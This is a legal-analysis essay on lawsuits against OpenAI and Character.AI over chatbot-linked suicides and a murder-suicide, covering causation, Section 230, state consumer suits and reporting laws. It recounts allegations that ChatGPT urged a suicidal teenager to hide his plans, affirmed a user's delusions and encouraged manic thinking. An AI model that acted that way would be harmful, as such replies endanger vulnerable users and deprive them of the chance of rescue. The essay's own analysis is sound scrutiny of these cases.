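In California, plaintiffs must show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in the death. Ayanian, in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, traces this test to a 1991 California Supreme Court decision and expects the negligence and wrongful-death claims to depend on causation. The counterfactual still matters under this test, because California's standard jury instruction includes an optional sentence saying that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it.

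Adam's parents could ask jurors to compare what happened with at least three alternatives: no ChatGPT, a ChatGPT that refused to discuss suicide, or one that alerted his parents. Without ChatGPT, Adam might have searched the web or talked to a friend. A refusal might have led him to talk to a person, or left him feeling rejected. An alert would have given his parents a chance to act if it had reached them. OpenAI introduced such alerts after the family sued, but none arrived on the new accounts that Common Sense Media tested.

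One allegation bears directly on the third alternative. Adam allegedly wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, and ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep it hidden. If the full transcript confirms this, it is the family's best evidence on the counterfactual, because a different reply might have preserved a particular chance of rescue. OpenAI can respond by citing Adam's statements that people had already ignored him.

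The law is stricter with claims that a company failed to save someone. In *Bromme v. Pavitt* (1992), a case about a late cancer diagnosis, a California appeals court held that a family cannot recover damages for a death unless the patient would probably have survived with proper care. Suppose a better safeguard would cut suicide attempts among high-risk users from 5% to 4%. A regulator would consider preventing one attempt in five important, but a claimant who relied on that statistic alone would show only a 20% chance that the safeguard would have prevented the attempt. Families therefore have good reason to focus more on what ChatGPT said to encourage the death than on what it failed to do.

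### When suicide breaks the chain

Families also face an old legal rule that did not arise in the K.G.M. trial, because K.G.M. survived. American courts traditionally treated suicide as a free act that broke the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and the death. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a man developed a mental disorder after a train collision and killed himself eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act, not the railway's negligence, was the legal cause of his death.

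Courts have since made exceptions. A hospital or jail can be liable for failing to protect a suicidal person in its charge. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court said that a defendant who intends to cause serious mental distress can be liable if that distress is a substantial factor in a suicide. A merely negligent defendant is liable only if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse.

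The Raines' lawyers call OpenAI's design choices deliberate, but a company can choose to keep users talking without intending to distress them. The exception for uncontrollable impulses is also a problem for the family, because a transcript in which someone discusses suicide over several months can look like evidence of planning, and so of control. The family can answer that the chatbot shaped the planning, but a psychiatrist would have to show that Adam's illness had left him unable to stop.

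A more promising argument is that suicide cannot excuse a defendant whose conduct was wrong because it raised the risk of suicide. Many courts now ask whether the death was foreseeable, and a company whose software labelled 377 messages as concerning self-harm will struggle to argue that it wasn't. Foreseeability decides whether the law will hold OpenAI responsible for its part in the death, but the family still has to prove that OpenAI contributed to it.

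OpenAI may also argue that it had no duty to prevent the death. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court refused to impose such a duty on pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man, because they were not professional therapists. That precedent helps OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT should have sent Adam to a doctor, but is less useful against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged him.

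### Who wrote the words

Section 230 kept other users' posts out of the social media claims, but it doesn't protect a company that helped create the material, even in part. OpenAI has invoked the law in its defense against the Raines' lawsuit, although its own product, ChatGPT, generated the replies.

The company's best argument is that the model learned from other people's writing and responds to what the user types. This seems weak, since most writers learn from others and answer questions, and we still treat what they write as their own. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect text an AI system generates. The protection may be stronger when a chatbot repeats a web page. eDiscovery Today's *Case that Will Rewrite AI* (2026) treats the question as open and notes that claimants are emphasising design anyway.

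In the K.G.M. trial, the judge told jurors to disregard harm from posts. If Section 230 does not apply to chatbots, jurors can consider a chatbot's words, and families could rely on the research most closely tied to self-harm, which is about what people read.

Companies also argue that chatbot replies are speech protected by the First Amendment, and that product liability law does not apply because a chatbot is a service. Both defences came up in the first wrongful-death case of this kind. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son became intensely attached to one of its chatbots and died by suicide. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the claims proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

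Lawyers disagree about whether Conway's ruling treated the app as a product. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) says it did, while Mondaq considers the question open. Conway had to decide only whether the claims could go forward, assuming Garcia's allegations were true. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court examined whether the chatbot had contributed to the boy's death. OpenAI has argued in its filings that ChatGPT is a service, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If judges agree, families could not sue under strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, but they could still sue for negligence.

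### One killing in two courts

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Both estates have sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, using different law firms. A bank acting for Adams's estate sued in state court in San Francisco, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court about three weeks later, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the second case. Daily Journal (2026) reports that Seeborg refused in April 2026, finding "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything.

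Hagens Berman, the firm in the federal case, alleges that Soelberg spent hundreds of hours with GPT-4o and that it repeatedly affirmed delusions related to his mental illness. The firm concedes that he was vulnerable when it describes a delusional world he was "more than ready to believe." His illness may explain why the replies affected him so strongly, but it might also have led him to violence without them.

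His mother's estate also has to show that his delusions led him to kill someone else. OpenAI disputes a similar link in a Florida case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A company with a system built to detect suicidal messages can more easily foresee a user's suicide than an attack on someone else.

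The two Soelberg cases may also show how much the outcome depends on rules of evidence. A federal judge applies a stricter test to expert witnesses than a California judge does, so an expert on chatbots and delusions might be allowed to testify about these deaths in one court but not the other.

### The coordinated cases

In February 2026 San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together 12 California cases against OpenAI, including those brought by the Raines and on behalf of Soelberg's mother. OpenAI supported the move, and the Raines and the bank opposed it. The order paused every case until a single trial judge took over. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the claimants. By December the group had grown to 33 cases, according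 to Focal News, the only outlet to give that number. Schulman does not appear to have set a trial date for the Raine case or ruled on causation.

Five of the first eight cases listed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48. Others concern delusions or suicide attempts. In one, a man with bipolar disorder says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before he attempted suicide (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). Survivors can explain how they understood a reply and what they did next, though they may reinterpret the reply once they regret what they did.

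The claimants' lawyers asked for coordination, arguing that the cases share a product, often the same version, and alleged defects such as excessive flattery, memory for intimate details, and constant availability. A handful of experts will probably address general causation for all of the cases, and they have much less research to draw on than the experts in the social media cases. The lawyers asserted in their request that chatbots "can cause psychosis", but published case reports cannot establish that. California's courts allow an expert to draw a causal conclusion before the research is complete, which suits a new product better than one that hundreds of studies have already examined with conflicting results.

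Coordinating the 33 cases won't make them representative. A family's lawyers can read the chats before deciding whether to sue, so cases in which the chatbot responded well are unlikely to reach court. The lawsuits therefore make harmful replies to people who died look more common than they are.

In the Habib case, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says Mathias had no history of mental illness and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. OpenAI therefore can't rely on prior vulnerability, its main answer to the Raines. But this doesn't prove that ChatGPT caused his death, because teenagers can hide depression, and some people die by suicide without any cause that investigators can identify.

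### States that sue over safety claims

Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June. The eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, but each is in its own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. They emphasize what the company told parents, and also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent.

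Transcripts are much stronger evidence for these claims than for a family's, because the states do not have to prove what would have happened to a teenager without the chatbot. If OpenAI tells parents that ChatGPT directs distressed teenagers to help, a reply that encourages suicide contradicts that statement whatever the teenager did afterwards. But a few bad replies among billions do not prove that a general assurance of safety was false, so the states will need to show how often such replies occur, or that OpenAI knew of a weakness it didn't disclose.

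The suits also cover bad tax advice, dangerous medical advice, and, in Iowa, the testing of autonomous software agents. If a jury finds against OpenAI on a mixture of these claims, the verdict will provide little evidence about suicide. If the states settle, as most did with Meta, there may be no finding.

### Official records that could add evidence

California passed the first law that requires companies to report on chatbots and suicide. Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs. It requires their operators to have a protocol for suicidal users. From July 2027, operators must also report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to crisis services and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts.

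The number of referrals will be hard to interpret. It would rise if more users were suicidal, or if a company got better at detecting them. One person may also account for many referrals. Adam Raine allegedly received more than 100. The law does not require companies to report what happened to users after a referral, which researchers would need to know to judge whether referrals help. The reports would be more useful if they also gave the number of different users referred and the rate of detection errors.

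In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they measure and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children. The agency can demand this information to study an industry without accusing any company of wrongdoing. The answers could reveal internal experiments like Meta's Project Mercury, if the companies have run any, but companies can ask the agency to keep commercially sensitive material confidential.

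Coroners could help to correct the selection bias in the lawsuits, because in England and Wales they investigate suspected suicides whether or not the family blames a company. If they routinely asked whether anyone had examined the person's chatbot account, researchers could count the deaths in which a chatbot played a part, including those in which it offered help. Coroners would need to record "examined, nothing found" separately from "not examined", a distinction that the UK study of 595 young people's suicides mostly could not make. A fair comparison would also need similar information about living people who had felt suicidal.

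### What carries over from the social media cases

A chat transcript answers questions that a feed record cannot, but it has gaps of its own:

| | Social media feed | Chatbot transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the material | Mostly other users | The company's product |
| What the user saw | Often unknown without the company's data | Largely known, if the family can open the account and nobody deleted chats |
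| Missing information | Why each post appeared | Which version and hidden instructions produced each reply |
| Who steered the exposure | The user's viewing habits and the algorithm | The user's messages and the model |
| Comparison for the same person | The posts a time-ordered feed would have shown | The replies another version would have given |

Chatbot cases therefore largely avoid the dispute over other people's posts, which also removes much of the uncertainty about exposure. The parties can still dispute whether the user or the product steered the interaction. OpenAI can argue that Adam asked the questions, just as TikTok can argue that a teenager lingered on the videos.

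The two sides dispute the role of the user's prior vulnerability, as they did in K.G.M.'s case, and the substantial-factor test again lets a jury find against a company without deciding that it was the only cause. Lawyers can also still select the evidence that favors their side, though this problem is easier to fix with chatbots. Independent raters who do not know which side hired them could classify every message in a transcript, so that jurors would not have to weigh the worst replies chosen by one lawyer against the best chosen by the other.

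The last row of the table allows a test that has no equivalent in most earlier product cases. If OpenAI has kept the old models, an expert could send Adam's messages many times to the version that preceded the February 2025 change and measure how often its replies differed from those he received. That would show how the change affected the product. But Adam might have written something else after the first different reply, and no model can show what he would have written.
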